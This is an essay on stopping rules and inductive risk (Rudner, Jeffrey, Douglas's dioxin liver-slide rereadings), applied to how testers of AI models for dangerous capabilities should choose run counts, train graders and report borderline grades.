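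Steele (2013), in *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference*, distinguishes analysing a result from planning a test. Bayesians who already have a result need not consider what other results were possible, but they must consider all the possible results when choosing a test, so they can still object to a plan that is likely to mislead.

Bayesians may also need the stopping rule for practical reasons. Gelman (2014) notes in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* that the rule can affect both the inference and the checks on whether the statistical model fits. For instance, if a developer updates an AI model halfway through a test, an analysis that assumes a constant success rate will be wrong, and the error will depend on when testing stopped.

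The dispute can affect whether testers rule out a capability. Suppose a model succeeds only on the last of 300 runs, and the testers want to show that its success rate is below 1%. The p-value is 0.20 if they had planned 300 runs, but just under 0.05 if they had planned to stop at the first success, so only the second plan lets them rule out a rate of 1% at the usual 0.05 threshold. A Bayesian who considered every rate equally plausible beforehand would put the chance of a rate below 1% at about 80% in both cases. Testers should publish the stopping rule and every result so that readers can use either approach. If the question is only whether the model can ever succeed, one genuine success is enough under any stopping rule.

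The likelihood principle doesn't justify training graders until they reach an agreement target and then reporting only the last round, because the principle applies to all the data, including the rounds that failed. Combining the rounds doesn't fully solve the problem, because the graders may have improved along the way. After training ends, the team should measure agreement once more on new responses and report that figure, whatever it is. Both Mayo and a Bayesian could accept this.

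### How much evidence is enough

People who agree about how strong the evidence is can still disagree about whether it is strong enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this is partly an ethical question. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, he wrote, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

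The argument applies directly to the number of runs in a test. Testers need 299 straight failures to rule out a 1% success rate, but a model that succeeds 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing that many runs in a row. They need 459 failures to cut that chance to 1%, and 688 to cut it to 0.1%. Testers can use statistics to calculate how many runs each level of risk requires, but not to decide which level is acceptable.

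Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor might give it to children, and a vet might give it to pet monkeys. The evidence that it's safe might be strong enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who just declares the vaccine safe or unsafe can't serve both the doctor and the vet.

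Suppose there is a 1% chance that the batch is contaminated. Using it is worthwhile if the harm from a contaminated batch is less than 99 times the benefit of a good one. If the harm is 20 times the benefit for monkeys and 500 times for children, the vet and the doctor can both decide correctly from the same probability, the vet to use the vaccine and the doctor not to.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but called this one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that scientists lacked a satisfactory theory for assigning such probabilities, and that textbooks state physical laws without attaching probabilities to them.

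Wavell thinks Rudner's argument shows that ethics matters when people accept hypotheses for medical or social purposes, but not when they accept them only to advance knowledge. This restriction makes little difference to dangerous-capability tests, because developers use the results to decide on safeguards. John Norton goes further in *Epistemic Virtues* and denies that Rudner established his conclusion.

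Jeffrey's approach of reporting a probability works well for these tests when someone can estimate one, because outsiders can then weigh the danger against the burden of safeguards themselves. They can't do that with a statement that the model "does not cross the threshold", or with an answer as broad as the lowest option in the Opus 4.6 survey.

### The dioxin slides

Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that researchers can't keep values out of science by reporting a probability, because they have already made judgements about ambiguous data by that point. The people who use the probability may never hear about those judgements.

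Her main example is a cancer study that Richard Kociba and others at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and mounted samples of the rats' livers on slides. Regulators relied heavily on the study to set limits for dioxin in the environment. A pathologist reread the female rats' slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and seven pathologists reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The table shows how many rats had liver tumours according to each reading.

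| Daily dose per kilogram of body weight | 1978 (original study) | 1980 (for the EPA) | 1990 (for the paper industry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 (10%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |
| 1 nanogram | 3 of 50 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 10 nanograms | 20 of 50 (40%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 100 nanograms | 34 of 50 (68%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The pathologists found tumours in 66 rats in 1978, 84 in 1980 and 30 in 1990. The 1990 group used a newer system for classifying liver abnormalities, so these counts don't prove bias, even though their order matches what the 1980 and 1990 sponsors might have wanted. Even with the new system, the group's seven pathologists often disagreed and had to vote. A published account called the result a consensus when at least four of them agreed.

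All three readings show a statistically significant increase in tumours at the two higher doses and none at the lowest, so the disagreement affected how dangerous dioxin looked but not whether it appeared to cause cancer in rats. At 10 nanograms, the tumour rate was 35 percentage points above the control group's in the 1980 reading, but only 16 points above it in the 1990 reading. The 1990 reading shows the larger effect when the rates are compared as a ratio. The rate was nearly eight times the control group's in 1990 and about three times in 1980, because the stricter pathologists found so few tumours in the control group. Uplift trials have the same problem, so a developer that sets its threshold as a multiple of the control group's score should also report the difference between the two groups' scores.

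Each pathologist had to decide how to classify borderline slides. Calling them harmless would make dioxin look safer and risk weak regulation that harms the public, while calling them tumours would risk imposing unnecessary costs on industry. Maine did relax its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading. Douglas concludes that pathologists who can foresee such consequences have to take them into account.

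Blinding can't be relied on to remove this responsibility. A pathologist who doesn't know which rats received dioxin can't tell which way a mistake would push the result, but at the two higher doses, most livers with tumours also showed visible signs of poisoning, so an experienced pathologist could often tell that a rat had received a lot of dioxin. Douglas still supports blinding as a protection against seeing what one wants to see. She also accepts Hempel's point that wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it. In her view, values should influence only how much evidence people demand.

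Scientists also disagreed about the lowest dose. Some took the lack of a significant increase at 1 nanogram as a sign that small doses are safe. Others pointed out that a study with 50 rats per dose couldn't detect one extra tumour per 100 rats, which would be a serious risk for a population of millions. Douglas reports that countries assuming a safe dose set their acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not. Testers who run a model 50 times without a success must likewise choose whether to treat the capability as absent or as undetected.

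Douglas wrote about toxicology, but her reasoning arguably applies even more strongly to a test of one model against a fixed threshold. Such a test has no control group to offset grading errors, so even a grader who doesn't know which model wrote a borderline response can foresee that passing it will make the model look more dangerous.

This doesn't mean that each grader should weigh the consequences of a mistake privately. If one grader worries about an attack and another about blocking vaccine research, they will grade the same borderline response differently, and nobody reading the scores will know why. Discussing the response until they agree would hide the difference, as the pathologists' vote did. Testers can instead let graders mark a response as borderline, or give the probability that it would work. This extends Jeffrey's proposal to the individual grades. The people responsible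 for the safeguards can then decide how to count the borderline responses, and also publish the result of counting them the other way.
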